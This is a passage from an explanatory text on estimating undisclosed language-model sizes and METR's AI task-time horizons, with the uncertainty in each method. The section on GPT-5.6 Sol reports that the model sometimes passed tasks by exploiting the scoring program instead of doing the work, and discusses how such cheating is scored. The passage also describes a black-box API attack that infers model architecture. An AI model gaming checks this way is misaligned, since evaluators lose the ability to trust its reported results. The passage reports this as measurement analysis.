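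Kerr and colleagues mention another worry, that sceptics or political opponents will exploit stated uncertainty to cast doubt on the evidence. The trust experiments didn't test this, because participants read the statement without hearing anyone argue against it. An opponent of the bridge repair could quote the 0.5% and demand proof that the probability exceeds 1%, while a supporter could quote the 20% and demand proof that it is below 1%. Both would describe the range accurately, but they disagree about what the city should do when the evidence is inconclusive. The same question arises when AI developers report that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. Leaving out the range would hide this disagreement without resolving it. The city can make the range harder to exploit by deciding, before the engineers report, whether to repair the bridge unless they show that the probability is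 below 1%, or only if they show that it is above 1%.

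## Estimating the size of undisclosed language models

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training and store everything the model has learned. Size affects how much a model costs to run, and without knowing it, nobody can tell whether one model outperforms another because its methods are better or because it is larger. When developers don't disclose a model's size, researchers infer it from what the model has memorized or how quickly it responds.

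The target here is a model's total parameter count, and the sentence that defines the target has to specify this. A dense model uses all its parameters to produce every word, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them for each word, so its active parameters may be a small fraction of its total.

### How a bound became a point estimate

In April 2026, a researcher proposed measuring size through obscure facts. A model can't work out by reasoning when a small town was founded, so if it knows the year, it must have stored it. Storage takes space, which gives a lower bound:

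parameters ≥ bits of stored facts / bits that one parameter can hold

Published estimates of how much information a parameter holds in practice range from 1.4 to 3.6 bits, and a parameter stored in 8 bits cannot hold more than 8.

The lower bound is valid but gives almost no information about the size of a large model. The researcher's test has 1,400 questions. Even if each answer took 20 bits to store, all of them would fit in 28,000 bits, or 3,500 parameters at 8 bits each. Using this method to prove that a model has trillions of parameters would require counting nearly all the information it stores.

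The method uses a calibration curve instead.

1. Sort the questions into seven tiers of 200, from the capital of Norway to the country in which a mountain called Tadekho Hill lies (Canada).
2. Put them to models of known size and average the seven tier scores to get an overall score A.
3. Fit the line A = α × log₁₀(N) + β, where N is the number of parameters in billions.
4. For a model of unknown size, invert the line: N = 10^((A − β)/α).

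Step 3 replaces a lower bound with a proxy estimate. The storage bound holds regardless of how the developer trained the model. The fitted line gives the size at which a typical calibration model would get the same score, but a particular model may store more or less knowledge than is typical for its size. The estimate could therefore be biased in either direction, and the storage argument no longer guarantees that the true size is above it.

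The first version used 89 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The slope α was 0.147, and the 90% prediction interval extended a factor of 3.0 above and below the estimate. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 3.2 to 29.0 trillion. The 9.7 trillion figure circulated widely on social media.

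### The audit

Two other researchers soon reran the analysis from the published code and found two main problems.

The first was in the scoring, which gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a refusal. The paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly on hard questions more often. Their higher scores made the fitted line flatter, so 10 more points multiplied the estimated size by 4.8, compared with 2.3 when negative scores were kept.

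The second problem was in the questions. The auditors flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, most in the harder tiers. Many of the flagged questions asked for the research field of a computer scientist who shared a name with another researcher.

| | First version (trillions of parameters, 90% interval) | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–29.0) | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) |
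| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.3–12.1) | 1.1 (0.20–6.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 (actual size 1.04) | 3.1 (1.0–9.4) | 0.68 (0.12–3.9) |
| DeepSeek V3 (actual size 0.67) | 0.59 (0.20–1.8) | 0.56 (0.10–3.2) |

The 90% factor widened from 3.0 to 5.7. Apart from Google's Gemini 3 family, the highest estimates for closed models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Each estimate for GPT-5.5 lies outside the other's 90% interval. The intervals account for the calibration models' scatter around the line but not for the choice of scoring rule, which mattered more.

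The auditors praised the method's basic idea but took the drop as evidence that its estimates are unreliable. They did not offer 1.5 trillion as the correct figure.

### Which scoring rule?

In reply, the researcher published estimates under different rules. The table shows those for GPT-5.5 when it answers without reasoning first. (The headline of 9.7 trillion came from the variant that reasons first, and the corresponding figure without reasoning was 8.8.)

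| Points lost for a wrong answer | Tier scores floored at zero | Fit to all open models (R²) | Estimate from all open models (trillions) | Estimate from mixture-of-experts models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no difference | 0.908 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The estimates run from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The researcher conceded that he should have reported a range instead of a single number, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

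Any scoring rule is a convention, and the floored scores fit the known models better, so the floor is defensible. But most of the calibration models are far smaller than GPT-5.5, and a rule that ranks them well may still be wrong above a trillion parameters. The auditors found an even better fit (0.925) with a penalty of 0.25, but rejected it because the sizes it gave for closed models seemed too low to them. Rejecting a rule for that reason is risky, because the estimate then depends on what the analyst expected to find.

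### The revised version

The revision removes the penalty, so the score is simply the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the tiers, and the floor has no effect. It uses 1,311 cleaned questions and 93 open-weight models. The slope is 0.159, the intercept 0.242 and the 90% factor 3.2. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6%, so

N = 10^((0.826 − 0.242)/0.159) = 10^3.67 ≈ 4,700 billion

or 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Under the same scoring rule, the reply to the audit had given 7.6 trillion. Other changes, presumably to the questions and the calibration models, therefore moved the estimate by a factor of 1.6. Within the revised data, changing the penalty and the floor still moves it between 1.0 and 4.9 trillion.

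The revision also now describes the figures as effective knowledge capacity, in parameters of an equivalent open model. To say that GPT-5.5 recalls as many of these facts as we would expect from an open model with 4.7 trillion parameters is little more than a restatement of the test result, whereas saying that it has 4.7 trillion parameters also requires assuming that OpenAI's training stores facts about as efficiently as other developers' does.

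Some evidence supports that assumption. Among open models of the same size, newer ones recall hardly more of these facts than older ones. The gain is 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval that includes zero, and the auditors had found no clear trend in the first version either. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rise by about 2 points a month at a fixed size, so a calibration curve based on that test would soon be out of date. Fact recall is therefore the better proxy for size, but its stability among open models doesn't show that a closed developer uses similar training data.

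When the researcher left out one calibration model at a time and predicted its size from the rest, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of 3. The largest error was for Nemotron-70B, estimated at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its actual size. Many of the calibration models are close relatives, so errors may be larger for models from a developer with none in the set.

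The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because only two calibration points lie above one trillion parameters. When one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion), answers without reasoning first, its score implies a size about ten times too small. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is three times the size of the largest calibration model, so it depends on the line staying straight beyond the calibration data. The line has to flatten eventually, since it would otherwise reach a score of 100% at about 58 trillion parameters. If its slope halves above 1.6 trillion, the estimate for GPT-5.5 rises to 14 trillion.

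GPT-4 provides a rough check on the revised line. It is widely reported to have 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. The line gives an estimate of 620 billion parameters, with an interval from 190 billion to 2.0 trillion. The reported size is within the interval but near its upper end.

### When a model refuses to answer

Some models decline questions that they could answer. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the score treats a refusal as ignorance. Losing 10 percentage points to refusals divides the estimated size by

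10^(0.10/0.159) = 4.3

which is more than the factor of 3.2 that the 90% interval allows for everything.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.6%, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scores 51.1%, which corresponds to 49 billion. In the fifth tier, the older model refuses 15% of the questions and the newer one refuses 85%. Anthropic may have changed the model's size too, but a 22-fold reduction is much less likely than a change in how readily the model answers "I don't know".

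Penalising wrong answers raises the estimates for models that refuse when unsure relative to those for models that guess. With no penalty, the revised method estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is about four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 (2.2 trillion parameters against 538 billion). With a penalty of 2 points, it estimates that GPT-4.1 is slightly smaller (1.3 trillion against 1.5 trillion). Differences between developers in these estimates therefore partly reflect how their models behave when unsure.

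The revised paper describes its estimates for models that often refuse to answer as lower bounds. For Claude Opus 4.8, it gives 236 billion parameters with a 90% interval from 74 to 753 billion. This interval is inconsistent with a lower bound, which would rule out any size below 236 billion. The upper end can't be right either, because it leaves only about a 5% chance of a larger size and makes no allowance for refusals. If Opus 4.8 has as much knowledge as Opus 4.6, which scored 11.6 points higher, the estimate would be about 1.3 trillion, far above 753 billion.

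The estimate of 236 billion parameters is biased downward, but it could still be too high, because Opus 4.8 may store more knowledge than is typical for its size, as Nemotron-70B does. The lower end of the interval is a better basis for a one-sided claim. Refusals can only lower the score, so "probably more than 74 billion parameters" is defensible if the scatter among open models also applies to Claude. The method gives no usable upper limit for this model.

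### Lower bounds from memorised books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) reports only lower bounds for closed models, not point estimates. In the test, a model predicts the next word of fragments from 37 popular texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Larger models tend to memorize these texts better.

The inference depends on two assumptions: that popular texts make up about the same share of every model's training data, and that a model's size affects its accuracy on these texts more than any other factor does, including the length of training and the model's design.

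In support of the first assumption, Nikolić shows that the order of texts from easiest to hardest to continue is largely the same across models. The average rank correlation between two models is 0.91, compared with 0.43 on four obscure texts. However, if one developer trained on all 37 texts twice as often as another, that developer's models would look larger, and the rankings couldn't be used to detect this because the order would stay the same. The comparison with the obscure texts is also weak, because chance can easily change a ranking of only four items.

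Nikolić derives two lower bounds on each unknown model's size and uses the higher one as the final figure. For the first, a statistical procedure reduces 444 accuracy measurements to a single score, and a curve fitted to 19 dense models converts the score into a size. When Nikolić left out each dense model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size, so half the estimate serves as a lower bound. The second bound is the size of the largest dense model that the unknown model significantly outperforms across the texts. When one dense model significantly outperformed another on this test, it was the larger of the two about 91% of the time.

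Nikolić checked this on 16 open mixture-of-experts models and reports that no bound exceeded the model's actual size, with bounds ranging from 11% to 86% of it. However, 16 independent cases without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 17%, by the calculation used earlier for a series without successes.

The record may not be perfect, either, because the bound may be too high for WizardLM-2-8x22B, the model behind the 86% figure. Its bound is 151 billion parameters and its listed size is 176 billion. The listed size appears to be 8 times 22 billion, based on the model's name, and that calculation would count any parameters shared by the eight experts more than once. The total commonly quoted for this design is about 141 billion, which is below the bound.

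This case also shows a drawback of taking the higher of two bounds. The comparison with dense models gave a bound of 124 billion parameters, which is valid for either size. Half the point estimate was 151 billion, and the rule selected it because it was higher. Before halving, the estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion, well above even the listed total. This contradicts Nikolić's argument for applying the curve to mixture-of-experts models, which is that the estimate can never exceed the total size.

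The next table compares the bounds with estimates from the revised fact-recall method. The range for Claude Sonnet 4 comes from applying the published line and 90% factor to its score.

| Model | Estimate from fact recall (90% interval) | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (503 billion–5.1 trillion) | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 billion–2.5 trillion) | 405 billion |
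| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion (15–157 billion) | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (334 billion–3.4 trillion) | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (677 billion–6.9 trillion) | 111 billion |

The two methods contradict each other only on Claude Sonnet 4, whose whole interval lies below the bound, probably because of its refusals. The other bounds are compatible with the estimates but rule out little. Most of them can't exceed 405 billion parameters because that is the size of the largest dense model available for comparison.

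Models with the same bound can differ in size. Four of the open models used for validation have a bound of 111 billion, but their listed sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 also have a bound of 111 billion. Nikolić interprets this as a sign that OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models, but the equal bounds don't support that conclusion.

### Speed, price and timing

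A model's speed gives an upper bound on its number of active parameters. To produce each token (a word or part of one), the computer has to read the active parameters from memory. As an invented example, suppose it reads 8 trillion bytes a second and produces 100 tokens a second for a single user. It can then read at most 80 billion bytes per token, so if each parameter takes one byte, the model has at most 80 billion active parameters.

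This upper bound depends on hardware and settings that the provider usually keeps secret. If each parameter takes half a byte, the limit is 160 billion active parameters. It is higher still if the system checks several proposed tokens in one pass. Even if the limit on active parameters is correct, it doesn't limit the total, so it can't be compared directly with Nikolić's lower bounds.

Estimates from price also require the analyst to guess the provider's profit margin. If a company sells below cost to win customers, its model will look smaller than it is. For these reasons, Nikolić considers economic estimates unreliable. However, refusals and training data hardly affect them, so an economic estimate that agreed with one from fact recall would support it more strongly than a second test of memory would.

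*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines timing with the probability that a model reports for each token it produces. A model calculates the scores of all possible next tokens from an internal list of numbers. Across many prompts, the scores can vary independently in only as many ways as the list has entries, so analyzing the reported probabilities can reveal the list's length. The time to the first token depends on the list's length and the number of layers in the model. Once the list's length is known, measuring this time for prompts of different lengths gives an estimate of the number of layers, and from there the parameter count.

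In tests on 32 open models, the estimated length was wrong by 23% on average. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was wrong by about 53% on average when the length estimate was accurate. An average doesn't show how large the worst errors are, so this result isn't necessarily better than a 90% factor of 3.2. For models with billions of parameters, the attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. On a commercial service, unknown hardware and other customers' traffic could also distort the timings.

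### A statement for GPT-5.5

Nikolić did not test GPT-5.5, so its estimate rests on fact recall alone. The rules in the first version and the revision give point estimates from about 1 to 10 trillion parameters. If all values in that range are equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 3.2 trillion and the choice of rule contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.5/√3, or 0.29 powers of ten. The scatter of the calibration models contributes about 0.31. Combined in quadrature, the two come to 0.42, which gives a 90% range of about 0.6 to 16 trillion, a factor of 4.9 on either side of the midpoint.

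The range extends below the revised version's 1.5 trillion because it allows for the choice of scoring rule. It includes no separate allowance for a bend in the line above the largest calibration models. A reader who wants to know whether GPT-5.5 has more than a trillion parameters can conclude that it probably does, with roughly a one in eight chance that it doesn't. A suitable statement would be:

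GPT-5.5 probably has between 0.6 and 16 trillion parameters in total, though OpenAI has not disclosed the number. The estimate comes from comparing how many obscure facts GPT-5.5 can state with how many open models of known size can state. The range allows for the scatter among those models and for different ways of scoring wrong answers. If GPT-5.5 declines questions that it could answer, its true size is probably towards the upper end of the range or above it. The estimate depends most on the assumption that the relation between size and recall continues beyond 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of the largest model used for comparison.

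## Estimating how long a task AI agents can complete

No company has a number it could publish to settle how long a task its AI agents can complete, as OpenAI could for the size of GPT-5.5. An agent is a language model that uses tools and works through many steps without help. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of task agents can complete from how often they succeed at tasks that people have also attempted. Its estimate, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

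A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure also applies only to the kind of work tested, mainly self-contained software tasks with clear criteria for success. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

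### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. The current public data cover 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, it relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

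For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are fitted to the model's results. The curve passes through 50% at t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that probability to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

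In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart, 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 37% at 30-hour tasks. Even the longest tasks in the suite are therefore too easy to show where the model's success rate approaches zero, and the fitted 50% point depends heavily on its results on shorter tasks.

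### What the interval covers

METR calculates its 95% confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of a new set of tasks by resampling the existing ones.

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way, and within each task, draw attempts.
3. Refit the curve and record the 50% horizon.
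4. Repeat many times and report the middle 95% of the horizons.

The interval accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite and in how individual attempts turned out. It can be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, January 2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

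The bootstrap does not account for error in the human times, because every resampled task keeps its recorded length. It also assumes that the logistic shape is correct and that the task families are a random sample of the tasks of interest. However, METR mostly writes tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage within a year or two. If these tasks differ from the software work people care about, resampling them will not show the difference.

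### Claude Opus 4.6, one source of error at a time

METR examined several of these omissions in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). It had just fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made the curves too flat, and the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note also shows how much other reasonable changes would move the estimate for Opus 4.6.

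| Analysis | 50% horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As reported, after the correction | 11 h 59 min | |
| All tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | About 9 h | −25% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | −40% |
| SIMEX correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min | −36% |
| Private tasks only, with the SIMEX correction | 5 h 20 min | −55% |

The second row is a test of the curve, not a proposed correction. Improving the model's record on short tasks lowers its estimated horizon by a quarter, which makes no sense as a statement about ability. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but language models occasionally fail them. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks, so removing them lowers the horizon.

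METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting success against task length, including curves that allow more failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across these methods. METR compared the methods by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Judging from its noise-corrected value, this curve puts the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, so the reported 12 hours comes from a method that predicted less accurately.

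The third row excludes the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most models' horizons change by only 5–10% without them, but Opus 4.6 did unusually well on four long machine-learning tasks in the public set, succeeding in 86–100% of its attempts at each, compared with 0–50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these four. If the successes are genuine, removing them shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate when a suite has few long ones, rather than correcting for bias. The bootstrap already covers that kind of uncertainty.

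The reduction for private tasks overlaps with the reduction for noise. Multiplying them would give about 4 hours 35 minutes, but METR got 5 hours 20 minutes when it made both changes together.

### Why noisy task lengths push the figure up

METR estimated the noise in human timings and expert estimates, using tasks with several timed attempts and tasks with both timings and an expert's estimate. About 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of 4.

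Random errors of this size make some recorded lengths too high and others too low, but the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths someone overestimated. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true lengths in a suite centre on 10 minutes and about two thirds of them lie between 50 seconds and 2 hours. If the recorded lengths are as noisy as METR's expert estimates, a task recorded at 20 hours will typically take slightly under 10 hours. Tasks of 10 hours are much more common in this suite than tasks of 40, so a task recorded at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter one that was overestimated than a longer one that was underestimated.

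An agent with a true horizon of 10 hours would therefore appear to have a horizon of about 20 hours. The estimate for an agent with a true horizon of 10 minutes would be roughly right, because overestimates and underestimates balance in the middle of the range. METR found the same pattern in its data, where the SIMEX correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon of any model before Opus 4.5. Noise also makes the curve too flat, as it did in the regression of test scores on study hours, which lowers the estimated 80% horizon.

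The size of the correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, the horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. METR says it can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task length at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10–15%. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths cannot fully explain the long horizons.

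### Failed human attempts

Discarding failed human attempts biases the task lengths in the opposite direction. If someone gives up after eight hours, the task would have taken that person more than eight hours, so the attempt is a censored observation. METR leaves such attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. In its January note, METR acknowledges that treating them as censored would increase the estimated task lengths and therefore the horizons.

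*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If this correction and the SIMEX correction multiply, the estimate for Opus 4.6 is between about 9 hours 50 minutes and 11 hours 10 minutes, close to the reported 12 hours. This agreement is a coincidence, since both corrections are uncertain. An analyst who applied only the SIMEX correction could report 8 hours, and one who applied only the correction for failed attempts could report 17. Either estimate would seem more rigorous than METR's.

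The estimate also depends on the type of average and on who is timed. METR notes that the arithmetic mean of people's times would be about 25% higher than the geometric mean. Engineers at leading AI companies would be faster than the people METR hired, as would anyone who already knew the codebase, so anyone reporting "skilled-human working time" has to specify which humans. METR means roughly a new employee or a freelancer with little background on the project.

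ErnestScribbler's results also show that systematic errors in human times could affect the horizons much more than random errors. Including random errors widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. But if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

### A stretch where longer tasks are hardly harder

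The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drop this assumption. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time:

log odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

In their Model 1, α describes an AI model's ability, and f is a curve that can rise at different rates but never falls. All the AI models share the same f and β.

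Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, which can differ from what its length predicts, and allows tasks in the same family to be hard or easy together. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same result. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, either every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running an AI model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

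In the fitted curve, difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is nearly flat and tasks of different lengths are about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Horizons between about 2 and 30 minutes are also poorly determined, for the same reason that a nearly flat calibration curve gives wide intervals.

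Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They compared the predictions on 12 measures, combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. They used the shared-slope logistic curve as the baseline, which had done better than METR's standard method on 11 of the 12 measures. Both of their models did better than this baseline on all 12.

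The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. For some of these, the new estimate falls outside METR's original 95% interval. For most individual AI models, though, the difference in predictive score is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest ones all the curves nearly coincide. The analysis therefore changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones. It also assumes the human times are correct, so it doesn't address the noise or the discarded attempts.

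### Moss's critique and METR's replies

A separate reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), claims that the data do not determine the shape of the trend. Moss fitted four shapes to the AI models in the current dataset: steady exponential growth, two that allow accelerating growth, and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The 50% horizon reaches one month around September 2028 with steady growth, and around November 2027 with the faster of the two accelerating shapes. With the shape that levels off, it almost never reaches one month.

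A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to 2019 and that some of these curves would fit the earlier AI models badly. Moss then refitted all four curves to the full data. They still fitted about equally well, although the older models introduced a bend that no single smooth curve followed closely. Moss's claim about the shape seems to hold, at least if the choice is among these four curves and based only on the data.

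Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A model that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length might succeed 99% of the time on an easier one and 17% on a harder one. If half the tasks of that length are easier and half are harder, its overall success rate is 58%. At 50%, the easier tasks raise the success rate as much as the harder ones lower it, so the problem affects only the 80% horizon. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss calculated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task.

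METR's researcher answered that its curve is fitted to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard, so it already comes close to describing a random task. Moss accepted that it was wrong to say METR's figure described a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that Moss had counted errors in the experts' time estimates as real differences in difficulty, which would make the horizon for a random task too short. The order-of-magnitude claim therefore looks doubtful, but the disagreement about the correct 80% figure remains large and depends on how much of the scatter is measurement error.

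The same statistician was surprised that critics paid so little attention to tasks without human timings. By his recollection, only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings.

### Two published statements

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

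If we treat the interval as a lognormal distribution, there is roughly a one in four chance that the true horizon is shorter than the reported "at least 16 hours". That wording makes more sense as a description of the test, which had reached the end of its reliable range. The lower end of the interval supports a one-sided claim about the model, "probably more than 8.5 hours", but even this ignores the noise in the task lengths, which matters most for the strongest models. The upper end is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data.

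The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol have a different problem, which is that they depend on how METR scores cheating. A model cheats when it passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for cheating with automatic and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious attempts before rescoring them. The estimated horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

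Counting cheating as failure estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time without cheating. This probably underestimates what the model could do if it didn't cheat, because it might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. But the estimate isn't a strict lower bound, since it has sampling error and depends on the recorded task lengths. Counting cheating as success estimates the length of task that the model can pass by any means. That may be useful to someone worried about agents that evade checks, but it isn't the length of task that the model can complete.

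Excluding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded on them as often as on its other attempts at tasks of the same length. This is the missing-at-random assumption from the unscored-cases example, and it would fail if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck.

The three values span a factor of more than 20, compared with 6.5 for the whole interval around Mythos Preview, so the definition of success matters more here than sampling error. The three values do not form an interval, and their midpoint has no meaning. Two are far above 16 hours, and the largest is nine times the length of the longest task. A report that gives only one value should give 11.3 hours and state that cheating counted as failure.

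### Which conclusions survive a constant bias

Suppose METR's recorded horizons are all too long or too short by the same factor c. Taking logarithms gives

log₂(recorded horizon) = log₂ c + log₂(true horizon)

The bias adds the same amount to every point on a logarithmic chart, so it moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time depends only on the slope, so it is correct whatever c is.

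| Claim | If all lengths are wrong by the same factor | If only the long tasks' lengths are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of one model, in hours | Wrong by that factor | Wrong mainly for the strongest models |
| Ratio of two models' horizons | Correct | Wrong if one model depends more on long tasks |
| Doubling time | Correct | Wrong, especially over recent years |
| Date when the horizon reaches one month | Shifted by log₂ c doubling times | Wrong in both the starting level and the growth rate |

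With a four-month doubling time, even the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's analysis would move the date in the last row by only about five months. This is why METR's January note treats the rate of growth as the main result and the horizon of any one model as much less certain.

Estimates of the doubling time depend more on the period chosen than on the method. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated about seven months for the period since 2019. Poleg's chart of METR's later results shows about 188 days over the full period and 129 days since 2023. Moss, assuming steady growth, estimates 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1). ErnestScribbler treated human times in several different ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

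The bias does not cancel if it grows with task length. Suppose that in one year the recorded horizon of the best model rises from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If people timed the one-hour tasks accurately but experts estimated the eight-hour tasks at twice their true length, the real increase is from 1 hour to 4, which is two doublings, or one every six months.

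The same error matters much less over the full record. Task lengths in the suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. A factor-of-2 error at the top removes one doubling and lengthens the average doubling time by about 8%. The long-run trend is therefore robust to mistakes about long tasks, but the claim that progress has recently accelerated is more sensitive to them. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, made this point about the acceleration in 2025, because most of the longer tasks had no human timings.

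The bias from noise in the task lengths also varies between models. By METR's SIMEX estimate, the noise inflates the horizon of Opus 4.6 but hardly affects models before Opus 4.5. Correcting for it would lower the end of the trend by about two thirds of a doubling, or nearly three months of progress at the recent rate, and barely change the earlier part. ErnestScribbler raises another possible bias that the public data can't test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows.

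### Longer tasks without longer timings

When a suite no longer has tasks long enough to test the latest models, the obvious remedy is to add longer ones. METR did so in November 2026, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

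Adding longer tasks reduces the need to extend the curve beyond the data. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, and the chart depends more on such estimates as timing people becomes harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If METR relies on experts' estimates instead, an error that grows with task length would affect the newest models most, and the bootstrap would not show it.

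Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not stay steady beyond the present range. If difficulty again rose little with human time among tasks of several days, horizons would jump without much change in ability, and if it rose steeply, progress would seem to stall. METR could limit both problems by timing people on even a small random sample of the new tasks and publishing how far off the experts' estimates were. The timed tasks would serve as a validation sample for the rest.

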